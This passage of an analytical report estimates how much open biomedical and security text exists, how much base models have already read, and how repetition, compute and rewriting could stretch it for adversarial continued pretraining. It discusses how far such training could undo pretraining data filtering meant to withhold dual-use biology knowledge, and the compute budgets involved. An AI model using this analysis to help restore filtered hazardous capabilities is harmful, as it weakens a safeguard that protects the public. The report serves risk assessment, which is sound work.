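The papers keep their original copyright, and OpenAlex grants no further rights, so users have to rely on its record of each paper's licence. Some of these records are known to be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex because they accepted a source only if they were confident that its licence information came from the copyright holder. They were worried about "license laundering", where someone other than the owner redistributes a work under the wrong licence.

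Langlais and colleagues did include OpenAlex in their Common Corpus, so two collections that both describe themselves as open can differ on whether to include it. The papers still count towards an estimate of how much text exists, but someone who has to defend the licence of every document can't include them.

### What US courts have decided about copying

Weinberg (2025) points out in *do open datasets matter* that a developer protected by fair use does not need the owner's permission, so the licence makes no difference. He also worries that people will take "openly licensed" to mean free of copyright problems. Most open licences require credit to the author, but Kandpal and colleagues concede that tracing a model's output to particular documents is still an unsolved research problem.

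US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had shown too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that such training would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle the question for generative models.

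Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. A settlement sets no precedent, and a court might value a journal article very differently. But at that price, a million papers from an unauthorised library would cost $3 billion, while training an eight-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 280 hours on a single H100. For a company that US authors can sue, the legal risk of using such a library is far greater than the cost of computing.

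A company can also obtain paywalled papers lawfully by buying mining rights from a publisher. In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine any text they have lawful access to, and lets everyone else do so unless the owner has opted out. STM reports that subscription-only publishing is still growing, largely because countries such as China and India are producing more research.

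### Whom each barrier binds

Most of these barriers are legal or reputational, so how much they matter depends on who is training the model. Universities have the most to lose from breaking a download rule, because a publisher or archive can cut off an entire campus. But they can use articles under non-commercial licenses more freely than companies can, and in Europe they have the research exemption. A university that follows the rules should be able to use most of the 73 billion tokens.

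A company can pay for the OpenAlex archive or a publisher's licence, but it is also a much more attractive target for a lawsuit. If it relied on fair use, it could keep about 58 billion tokens from PubMed Central, compared with about 41 billion if it used only the openly licensed articles.

Copyright does very little to stop a group working for a state that will protect it. Such a group can ignore download rules and crawler restrictions and use unauthorised libraries. PubMed lists 28.7 million papers with abstracts. At the usual length, their full texts would total about 240 billion tokens, more than three times the open literature. That is an upper limit, because older papers are often shorter and no library has all of them. The open total is therefore a minimum estimate of the text such a group could obtain.

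Ignoring copyright probably adds less text in security than in biomedicine, because most security text is already on the open web. The rest is mainly private, such as logs of security staff at work, and getting it requires the owner's cooperation or theft.

### Proposals to restrict hazardous biological data

Copyright does little to restrain the groups that most worry assessors, so some biosecurity researchers want direct control over access to a small part of biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in 2026, would sort data into levels by how much it could help a model gain dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open, while the higher levels would have safeguards such as checks on who is requesting access and secure computing systems that the data cannot leave.

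Supporters can point out that this kind of control binds everyone, including groups that ignore copyright, because no one can copy data that were never online. Experimental measurements are also slow and expensive to produce, so keeping new ones private could deny a capability to groups without good laboratories. And other researchers might lose little if the restricted set is small.

Critics of access restrictions have a strong case against applying them to published work. Too many people have copies of the open literature for it to be recalled, and people could use a list of newly restricted papers to learn which ones to look for. Access checks could also delay work on vaccines and outbreaks, and would most burden researchers in poorer countries who lack the right affiliations. A rule adopted in one country would not bind laboratories elsewhere. These objections are much weaker for unreleased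 data, where restrictions have the best chance of working.

It is uncertain how much a model would lose, since the filtering studies that Casper and colleagues cite and OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss support different conclusions. The token count cannot resolve this, because restricting as much as 1% of the open literature would remove only 0.7 billion tokens. The policy could therefore succeed or fail completely without noticeably changing the supply of text.

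## How much of the text a released model has already read

Most of the text that outsiders can obtain was also available to the base model's developer, who has often trained on it already. The size of a corpus therefore overstates how much of it is new to the model. By December 2026 the open biomedical literature contained about 76 billion tokens, but only 12 to 33 billion are likely to be new to Olmo 3, a 2025 model whose makers published its training data. For most other open-weight models, outsiders cannot make this estimate with any confidence.

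### Models with documented training data

Biomedical papers have been part of general training data for years. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, had separate sections for PubMed Central articles and PubMed abstracts. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, so anyone who now trains one of them on PubMed Central is partly repeating its original training.

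The Allen Institute for AI included peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, in the main training mixture for OLMo 2. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model was trained for one pass over that mixture, and the 32-billion-parameter model for one and a half.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched Dolma, an OLMo corpus, for the titles of 16,501 medical reviews from Cochrane, which combines the results of many studies on a question. They report that all the reviews were present. But a title can come from another paper's reference list, so a match does not prove that the corpus contains the review itself. OLMo 2 also used only some parts of the Dolma version they searched, although peS2o was one of them.

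For Olmo 3, the institute replaced peS2o with a much larger collection of academic PDFs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training used 805 billion tokens from this collection, or 13.6% of the main mixture. If a tenth of those tokens were biomedical, which is a guess, that would be about 80 billion, more than the whole open biomedical literature contains.

Security text overlaps with the training data at least as much. Olmo 3's web pages come from Common Crawl snapshots up to 31 December 2024, and its developers favoured pages about science and software. The estimated 12 billion tokens of security text on the open web come from the same period, so they would be new to the model only if a filter removed them.

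When a corpus is public, an assessor can check directly whether it contains a sample of documents. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses the search tool Infini-gram, which counts exact copies of a passage in OLMo 2's main corpus or the Pile in about thirty milliseconds. The count is a minimum, because the search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break, and the index leaves out the text from OLMo 2's final stage of pretraining. Searching for a few hundred random passages would still give a much better estimate of overlap than comparing lists of sources.

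### Models with undisclosed training data

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens but has not published the text. That total is almost 500 times the size of the open biomedical literature and about 2,800 times the size of the open security text. It was clearly large enough to include both, but it is not enough to tell which documents Alibaba included, how often it repeated them or what its filters removed.

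Some published corpus sizes are hard to interpret because the base model may have already been trained on part of the text. Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage from Qwen3-8B-Base, using 11.7 billion tokens of web text from FineWeb. Any developer could have used the same FineWeb pages, so outsiders cannot tell whether 10% or 90% of that text was already in Qwen3's training data.

Researchers have tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given document, which is called membership inference. Accurate prediction is one clue, because a model usually predicts text better after training on it, but a model also predicts ordinary phrasing well in documents it has not seen. Researchers can test these methods on OLMo because its training data is known. For a large recent model with undisclosed data, the safest assumption is that it trained on most of the open text from before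 its cutoff (the date when its developer stopped collecting data), since leaving out a whole field would usually take deliberate effort.

### Text newer than the cutoff

PubMed Central grows by about a million articles a year. At 7,400 to 9,600 tokens each, that would add 7 to 10 billion tokens if the full text of every article were available to anyone. The open literature grows by closer to 6 billion tokens a year, and slightly less than that is new to the model, because some additions are older papers and others appeared as preprints before the cutoff.

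Two years after Olmo 3's cutoff, about 12 billion tokens of open biomedical literature, about a sixth of the total, are newer than the academic PDFs it was trained on. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on those tokens once would take about 400 H100-hours.

Security has changed faster, though the amount of new text is small. More than a third of all vulnerability records date from 2025 or 2026, but they contain only 20 to 49 million tokens. New web pages account for more of it. If the 12 billion tokens of web text accumulated evenly over the twelve years of crawls, about 2 billion more would have appeared since.

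A model can also have different cutoffs for different sources. Olmo 3's PDFs and web pages run to December 2024, but its separate collection of arXiv papers ends in April 2023 and its Wikipedia text in March 2023. An assessor who counts only text published after the latest cutoff will miss some material that is new to the model, although the web crawl may have picked up copies of it.

Models may also know relatively little about text from the last few years before their training cutoff. Vladika and colleagues found that the number of times a review's title appeared in Dolma fell almost steadily with the review's year of publication, presumably because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. Five models' average scores on questions from the reviews were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' data ran to 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain most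 of the drop. But questions from newer reviews may also be harder, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the models having seen less of the newer text.

### Text the developer never collected or filtered out

Olmo 3's crawler obeyed websites' restrictions and did not bypass paywalls, so much of the text it missed is also missing from the estimates of open text. A group that uses only open sources will gain little from the missed text, unlike a hospital with its own patient notes.

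Small collections are an exception. The Olmo team preferred sources large enough to affect a model trained on trillions of tokens, and thought small but valuable ones were better suited to a later stage of training. The team could therefore easily have left clinical guidelines and curated security corpora out of the main mixture.

Filters removed much more. The team has published how many academic PDFs remained after each step:

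| Step | PDFs left (millions) |
|---|---|
| Collected by the crawler | 238 |
| In English, not spam, and successfully converted to text | 160 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 156 |
| After removing private personal information | 148 |
| After removing poor-quality documents | 108 |

The last step removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which could include some useful medical data. Together, the steps after conversion removed about a third of the successfully converted PDFs. Journal articles probably survived better than the average PDF, so a third is a reasonable upper limit for the biomedical literature. A third of the 64 billion tokens from before the cutoff is about 21 billion that Olmo 3 may not have read. Adding the 12 billion newer tokens gives the upper estimate of 33 billion, assuming that the crawler found nearly all the open papers.

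Filters of this kind are more likely to remove security pages. Cisco's researchers found that common quality filters discard vulnerability descriptions. Olmo 3's web filters removed pages with too many symbols or too few letters, which could exclude pages that are mostly code or program output.

The model was trained on some pages many times, on others once, and on others never. The Olmo team ranked web pages by quality and repeated the best ones. In one example from their paper, they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. One page from a security blog could therefore have influenced the model much more than another page from the same blog.

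### Why a document may be worth reading again

A model often has to read a rare fact more than once to learn it. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this with 2,048 invented facts, such as the existence of a spice made from celery stalks. They wrote many short texts stating each fact in different ways, mixed them into the training data of models with 360 million parameters, and asked the models multiple-choice questions.

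Accuracy in English rose from 34% for facts the models had never seen to about 96% for those they had seen most often. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The facts were invented, so the models could not have learned them elsewhere. The exact numbers may not apply to larger models, which usually need fewer exposures. Still, a result that appears only in one paper's abstract, findings and discussion gets about three exposures, far fewer than the 300 or so over which accuracy climbed steeply.

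In models trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question, rising to 5.9% with 7 billion parameters. For anyone adapting a model to medicine in another language, translated papers could therefore be largely new material, even if the model has already been trained on the English originals.

Evidence from real papers points the same way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores fit a curve:

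score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the curve gives a score of about 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 papers and 0.46 on one with 100,000. A tenfold increase in papers on a topic is associated with about the same improvement as doubling the model's size.

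The papers that the models recalled correctly also tended to be highly cited. Their median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. These results are correlational, and the number of papers on a topic only roughly indicates how much of it each model read. The curve explains only 60% of the variation in scores, but it suggests that specialist text would help small models most with subjects that few people write about.

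Experiments that change the training data support a causal link between the documents a model trains on and the facts it learns. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them generally hindered it, with exceptions in both cases. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a fact's frequency alone did not determine whether a model learned or forgot it, and examined whether the timing of its first appearance also mattered.

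Training on more text may also be the wrong way to fix some errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving them the text that originally came before each fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts, but they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts when they had to respond without reasoning first.

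Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in how often models had stored them, but often by more than 25 in how often models could recall them. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. These results suggest that rereading is less useful for the largest models. Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts, so they have more to gain from further reading. The results are weaker evidence about specialist literature, because developers usually include Wikipedia in training data and other sites copy it widely. A fact that is rare by Wikipedia's standards may still be much more common than a finding from a single paper.

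### What happens when a model has never read the text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the effect of removing text before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data. For the others, they removed documents that appeared to concern dual-use biology, meaning research that could help or harm people. This filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, so the team repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same for all the models.

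Choosing the longest answer to every question on the standard test gives a score of 46%, so the team excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and made a second version of the test without answer choices. On this second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on text related to what they had removed. The filtered models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. It is less than 0.1% of the original training, so the experiment doesn't show how a much larger corpus would affect the models. They suggest that good specialist text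 may be hard to obtain, but say that the link between the effort spent on a dataset and its effect is poorly understood.

The study is also limited to one fairly small size of model, and its questions test factual knowledge related to the hazard, not the ability to cause harm. The filters removed a lot of harmless text, and a filtered model could still help someone who supplied the missing information in the prompt.

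Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one experiment. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer could restore the removed material fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be expensive for an adversary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance more in the larger ones.

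These results imply that the same corpus adds more to a model that has never read it, because an unfiltered model already has much of the knowledge. But the extra gain may take a lot of training to appear, since 300 million tokens did not close the gap in *Deep Ignorance*. A gain measured on one base model is therefore a poor guide to what the same text would add to another with different training data.

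The frequency results also help explain why OpenAI saw little effect from halving several biology datasets for gpt-oss. On the curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, halving the number of papers on a topic lowers a score of 0.5 by only about 0.03. Removing nearly all the text on a subject, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, returns a model to the part of the curve where each exposure has the most effect. The same specialist corpus could therefore add little if a developer only thinned out a subject, but much more if the developer removed almost all of it, so an assessor needs to know which the developer did.

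## How far repetition and more compute stretch a fixed corpus

Training a model four times on the same text helps almost as much as training it once on four times as much text. After that, each pass adds less, and too many make the model worse. Four passes with an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 1,700 H100-hours for the open security text and 10,000 for the open biomedical literature, so a company with even a modest budget could run out of useful text before it ran out of compute. But most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, and models that have already trained on trillions of tokens seem to gain less from specialist text.

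### The cost of one pass

The openly licensed PubMed Central articles in the Common Pile contain 36.8 billion tokens. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 8 billion × 36.8 billion). Pretraining a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so one pass over the articles adds only about 0.1% more compute.

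For larger models, the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters that work on each token:

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | Operations for one pass | H100-hours at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-billion-parameter model | 8 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,230 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 37 | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 5,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 8.9 × 10²² | 62,000 |

R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a pass over the corpus takes much less compute than its full size suggests. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory, which rules out small machines. With 1,000 H100s, a pass would take about six hours for R1 and about two and a half days for Llama 3.1 405B.

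Small teams may need more time than the rule implies. Suryanto and colleagues report that training RedSage on 11.7 billion tokens of web text took about 3,200 A100-hours. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so this is roughly 1,000 H100-hours, two and a half times what the rule gives at 40% of peak. Part of the difference comes from attention, which the rule leaves out but which is no longer a small part of the work at the team's sequence length of 32,768 tokens. The team also did some of the computation twice to save memory, which added time. At their speed, one pass over the PubMed Central articles would take 13 days on their 32 chips.

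### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) compared repeated text with new text by training more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text it did not train on. At the largest size, a model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

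They also fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. In the notation of a later study, it is

equivalent new text = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

Here D_target is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of passes, e is the constant 2.718, and r₁ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. With one pass, the formula simply gives D_target. Muennighoff and colleagues found that r₁ was about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before it. For the 13 billion tokens of open security text and an eight-billion-parameter model, this gives:

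| Passes | Tokens trained on (billions) | Equivalent new text (billions) | Value of the last pass, compared with new text | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 100% | 430 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 85% | 1,700 |
| 16 | 208 | 136 | 38% | 6,900 |
| 40 | 520 | 194 | 8% | 17,300 |

The equivalent amount of new text can never exceed D_target × (1 + r₁), or 208 billion tokens here, however many passes the model makes. Researchers usually summarise the result by saying that four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that gains fade by about sixteen and are gone by about forty.

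### Mixing scarce text with general text

The 2023 experiments repeated all of the training text, but continued pretraining usually repeats only the specialist text and adds general text as replay. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a study from Apple published in May 2026, tests a similar mixture in more than 2,000 training runs. It finds that a model can often train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before its loss on that kind of text starts to rise.

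The number of passes depends on how much of the training the scarce text takes up:

r = h × D_total ÷ D_target

D_total is the total number of tokens in training, including repeats and general text, and h is the share that comes from the scarce source. Suppose a field has 10 billion unique tokens, and a group trains on 200 billion tokens, 40% of them from the field. The model then makes 0.4 × 200 ÷ 10 = 8 passes over the specialist text. If r₁ is 15, those 80 billion specialist tokens are worth 66 billion new ones. Doubling the training to 400 billion tokens at the same share gives 16 passes, worth 105 billion. The group would have doubled its compute to make the specialist text worth 59% more. (The value of 15 comes from the 2023 study and is only a stand-in, because r₁ could be different in a mixture.)

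To predict the loss, the Apple team add the general text:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × equivalent new text

In the formula, τ is the number of general tokens that one specialist token is worth for predicting specialist text. The general text never repeats, so its contribution keeps growing after that of the specialist text has levelled off. When the team used this formula to choose the share of scarce text, the typical result wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best possible choice, while a formula that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

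The best number of passes rises with the training budget and falls as the corpus gets larger. In one set of runs on Wikipedia and peS2o, the optimum was about 30 passes for the smallest version of the two collections and fewer than 7 for a version 25 times larger. The exact number matters little, since a fairly wide range of choices gave nearly the same loss.

These results conflict with the 2023 study less than they seem to. Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to four passes, while loss is lowest at 15 to 20 passes. The 2023 study still found gains up to about sixteen passes without mixing in any general text. Mixing clearly helps, but comparing 20 passes with 4 exaggerates how much.

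*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied repetition of medical text, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. With the amount of training data fixed, the best number of passes fell as models got larger and was higher for the kinds of text that the models ended up predicting well. The amount of repetition that works may therefore differ between fields, and a number measured on German web pages may not be right for case reports or vulnerability descriptions.

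### When repetition does harm

A model that trains on the same passages too often overfits: it starts to memorise them, and its predictions for other text get worse. The 2023 formula cannot represent overfitting because it treats the value of repeated text as levelling off but never falling. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates the loss of runs that failed partway through, including models trained for 44 passes.

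Later work has confirmed the problem. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), repeating the target text too many times raised the loss, both in fine-tuning and in training on general text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* explains the pattern with two curves. The error on the training text keeps falling, but the gap between that error and the error on unseen text keeps growing. With many passes over a small specialist corpus, the gap eventually grows by more than the training error falls, so the error on unseen text rises.

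Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage in hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They started from a standard formula for loss that treats all tokens as new, and added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, this is

penalty = P × R × N ÷ U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. Even this one-constant version fitted the results much better than the 2023 formula. A more detailed version showed that each additional pass does more damage than the last.

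Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending extra compute mostly on more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace's team tested both formulas by training the models they gave for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. Their own formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, which had a perplexity of 17.7 (perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better). The model from Muennighoff's formula, with 950 million parameters and seven passes, had a perplexity of 19.3.

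The ratio of parameters to unique tokens, N ÷ U, roughly indicates where overfitting is likely. The models in that comparison and others like it had between 0.8 and 4.4 parameters per unique token. An eight-billion-parameter model has 0.1 per token of open biomedical literature and 0.6 per token of open security text, so a few passes over either should be fairly safe. The ratio rises to 20 if the same model uses only the curated security text, about 0.4 billion tokens, and it is 31 for Llama 3.1 405B with all 13 billion tokens of security text. These last two cases are the ones to worry about, although the penalty describes models trained from scratch and a pretrained model may behave differently.

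### What strong regularisation and unlimited compute add

Most language models are trained with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero and so makes memorising harder. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced Lovelace and colleagues' penalty constant by about 70%.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned the weight decay for each size, larger models always did better. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. The best number of passes over the data was 16 for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and 8 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion.

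This seems to contradict *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), which concludes that for any fixed amount of data, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond some model size, even with unlimited compute. The results probably differ because Bryant and Liu's formula describes models trained with one set of settings, while Kim and colleagues chose new settings for every size. A model that is too large for its corpus under ordinary weight decay may be fine under stronger weight decay.

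Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than their projection for a single model of unlimited size. They estimate that the best combination of larger models and ensembles would match the ordinary method with about a fifth of the data. An ensemble takes more compute to run because every member has to process each request, but the team trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight others and kept 83% of the benefit.

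They also tried ensembling in continued pretraining on mathematical web text. An ensemble that made several passes over 4 billion tokens did better than an ordinary run on the full 73 billion, which is about the size of the whole open biomedical literature. The result suggests that ordinary methods can leave much of a corpus's value unused. But the ordinary run used other researchers' training settings, and repetition may help more in mathematics than in a field that consists mostly of facts.

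*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes another method with a smaller gain, which hides random words in the input as extra training. Even with strong weight decay already in use, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Each step needs more compute, but a group that has run out of text can spare it.

Qin and colleagues are less optimistic about repetition in large models. They find that r₁, which the 2023 study treated as a constant, falls as models get larger and as the amount of text per parameter rises. Under their fitted formula, repetition could give an eight-billion-parameter model the equivalent of at most about five times the open security text, or three times the biomedical literature, compared with sixteen times for both under the 2023 formula. The newer formula's estimates are quite uncertain because they extrapolate to a model 13 times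 larger than any Qin and colleagues trained. Still, both studies suggest that two or three passes can be useful, and they differ mostly on whether a tenth justifies the compute.

### A broader filter or another pass

A group that has run out of text can also broaden what it counts as part of the field. The Apple team tested this by ranking web pages by quality and training on different bands of the ranking. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens, while wider bands contained up to 982 million. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best model using the top 1% had a loss of 2.80, compared with a better loss of 2.33 for the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile, which excludes those top pages.

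Quality still mattered, since the top 1% gave the lowest loss throughout when the team cut all the sets to the same size. With ten times as much text in every band, the pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles stayed ahead of the wider band for the whole 30 billion tokens, because training rarely repeated them. A broader filter therefore helps only when a narrower one would force too much repetition.

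The security corpus Primus has 2.57 billion tokens at its loose cut-off and 0.23 billion at a strict one. The compute needed for one pass over the larger set is enough for 11 passes over the smaller, which by the 2023 formula would be equivalent to 1.9 billion new tokens. If only 60% of the larger set is about security, one pass over it provides about 1.5 billion relevant tokens, so the strict filter would be slightly better.

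With four times as much compute, the loose set becomes the better choice. The group could make about 45 passes over the strict set, equivalent to 3.5 billion tokens, or four passes over the loose one, equivalent to 5.7 billion after the same 40% reduction. This calculation treats irrelevant pages as useless, which probably understates their value, since they can also serve as replay. It also ignores overfitting, which would affect the strict set most. A group with plenty of compute should therefore generally prefer the looser filter, and published corpus sizes partly reflect how much compute the builders expected to have.

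### Models that have already trained on trillions of tokens

The repetition laws above all describe models trained from scratch, not continued pretraining. The largest model had 8.7 billion parameters in the 2023 study and only 805 million in the Apple study. A released model has already learned general English and a lot about the field, so it could gain less from the same specialist text.

Researchers have also fitted scaling laws for continued pretraining, mainly to decide how much replay to use. *D-CPT Law* (2024) adds the share of specialist text to a standard loss formula, so a team can use small trial runs to choose the mixture for a larger one. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) finds that loss follows a power law in both the share of specialist text and the number of training tokens. Under a power law, each doubling of the tokens reduces the remaining avoidable loss by about the same proportion,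 so the absolute gains shrink. Neither law was designed to predict when a small corpus starts to do harm.

In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), models with 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on up to 400 million tokens of US company filings, and their improvement slowed noticeably after about 250 million. Filings reuse a lot of standard wording, and a power law always looks flat eventually on a chart with linear axes, so the slowdown doesn't show that 250 million tokens is enough for any field.

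*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) took training much further, to a trillion tokens. The model's average score rose from 48.9 to 55.0 after the first 100 billion tokens, to 56.1 after 300 billion, and to 56.8 after the full trillion. The last 700 billion tokens added about a ninth as much as the first 100 billion. The researchers suggest that repetition caused the smaller gains, because most of the text came from the model's original training data.

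The benefit of further training also seems to depend on how much the base model has already trained. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds that this benefit levels off when the base model has trained on far more text than its size would normally call for. The study suggests that earlier fine-tuning experiments may have missed this because they used too few tokens.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares several released models given further training. On test items from after its cutoff, OLMo2-7B, originally trained on about 555 tokens per parameter, improved by 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale. Llama 3.1-8B, at about 1,870 tokens per parameter, improved by 0.02. The most heavily trained model, Llama 3.2-1B, got worse. Across all the models, the correlation between tokens per parameter and gain was −0.63, while the total compute in the original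 training predicted the gain poorly.

This is suggestive, but it rests on a few models from different developers. Llama 3.1-8B did not fit the otherwise steady decline, and smaller models tend to have more tokens per parameter, so size could explain part of the pattern. If the tokens-per-parameter ratio does drive the pattern, Qwen3-8B, the base model for RedSage, should be especially difficult to improve, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

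The Apple formula offers one possible explanation. Four passes over the 36.8 billion tokens from PubMed Central are worth 137 billion new tokens. If each of those is worth ten general tokens for predicting biomedical text, which is only a guess, they would add the equivalent of 1.4 trillion general tokens. That is a third of the 4 trillion tokens that OLMo2-7B trained on, but less than 4% of Qwen3's 36 trillion. Continued pretraining puts the specialist text last, which probably gives it more influence than this comparison implies, but the difference between the two models should remain.

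Llama 3.1 405B was trained on only about 39 tokens per parameter, so by that measure it has far more room to learn than the small models in its family. But larger models also overfit sooner on a small corpus. One or two careful passes over such a corpus could plausibly add more to a model this large than to a small one, but ten could easily do harm.

### Who runs out of text and who runs out of compute

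Four passes are a reasonable target for estimating when a group has used up its text. If the group adds an equal amount of general text as replay, the cost doubles:

| Text | Eight-billion-parameter model (H100-hours) | DeepSeek's R1 (H100-hours) | Llama 3.1 405B (H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, 13 billion tokens | 3,500 | 16,000 | 176,000 |
| Biomedicine, 76 billion tokens | 20,000 | 94,000 | 1,030,000 |

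A university laboratory with eight H100s has about 5,800 chip-hours a month. That is enough to train an eight-billion-parameter model on four passes over the security text or one pass over the biomedical literature. With software as slow as RedSage's, the laboratory could make only about two and a half passes over the security text. In security, a laboratory of this size is therefore close to the point where extra text and extra compute matter about equally. In biomedicine, it is still limited by compute.

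The RedSage team trained on only 5 of its 20 chunks of web text to save money, which is the clearest published case of a team running out of compute before it ran out of text. Training on the other 15 chunks would have taken about 300 more hours on the same 32 chips, or less than two weeks. The case is therefore poor evidence that security training in general lacks compute, though it is good evidence about one academic budget. The team also did not test whether the remaining chunks would have improved the model.

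RedSage had already used all 0.85 billion tokens of its curated text, the material its builders trusted most, so the only way to train on it further was to repeat it. The curated stage took only about 320 A100-hours, so three more passes would have taken less than a third as much compute as training on the web text.

A well-funded group could buy 400,000 H100-hours for $1 million, at an assumed price of $2.50 per hour. That is more than three times what four passes over the text of both fields would take with R1. With Llama 3.1 405B, $1 million would cover four passes over the security text, but four passes over the biomedical literature would cost about $2.6 million. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss, and such an adversary would be limited by data rather than compute in nearly every case here. More compute would help only if the adversary could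 find new text, generate more by paraphrasing existing text, or use methods such as ensembling.

With private text, compute can be the limit instead. The University of Florida records used to train GatorTron contain more than 82 billion words, or roughly 100 billion tokens at 1.25 tokens per word. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on them for one pass would take about 3,300 H100-hours, before any replay. A hospital with a similar archive and a single machine with eight H100s would need about two and a half weeks, and would probably run out of computing time long before it ran out of notes.

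## Writing new training text from old

A group that has run out of text can use a language model to rewrite the documents it already has. For small sources, training on the rewrites works much better than repeating the originals. In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model correctly answered 66% of obscure questions about a set of encyclopaedia articles after training on rewritten versions of them, compared with 16% after training on the articles themselves. The benefit is less certain for sources with billions of tokens, and rewriting cannot add facts that are in neither the source nor the model doing the rewriting.

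The new text can be a paraphrase, a set of questions and answers, or an explanation of how two ideas in a document are connected. Each version takes computing time to generate.

### Synthetic continued pretraining

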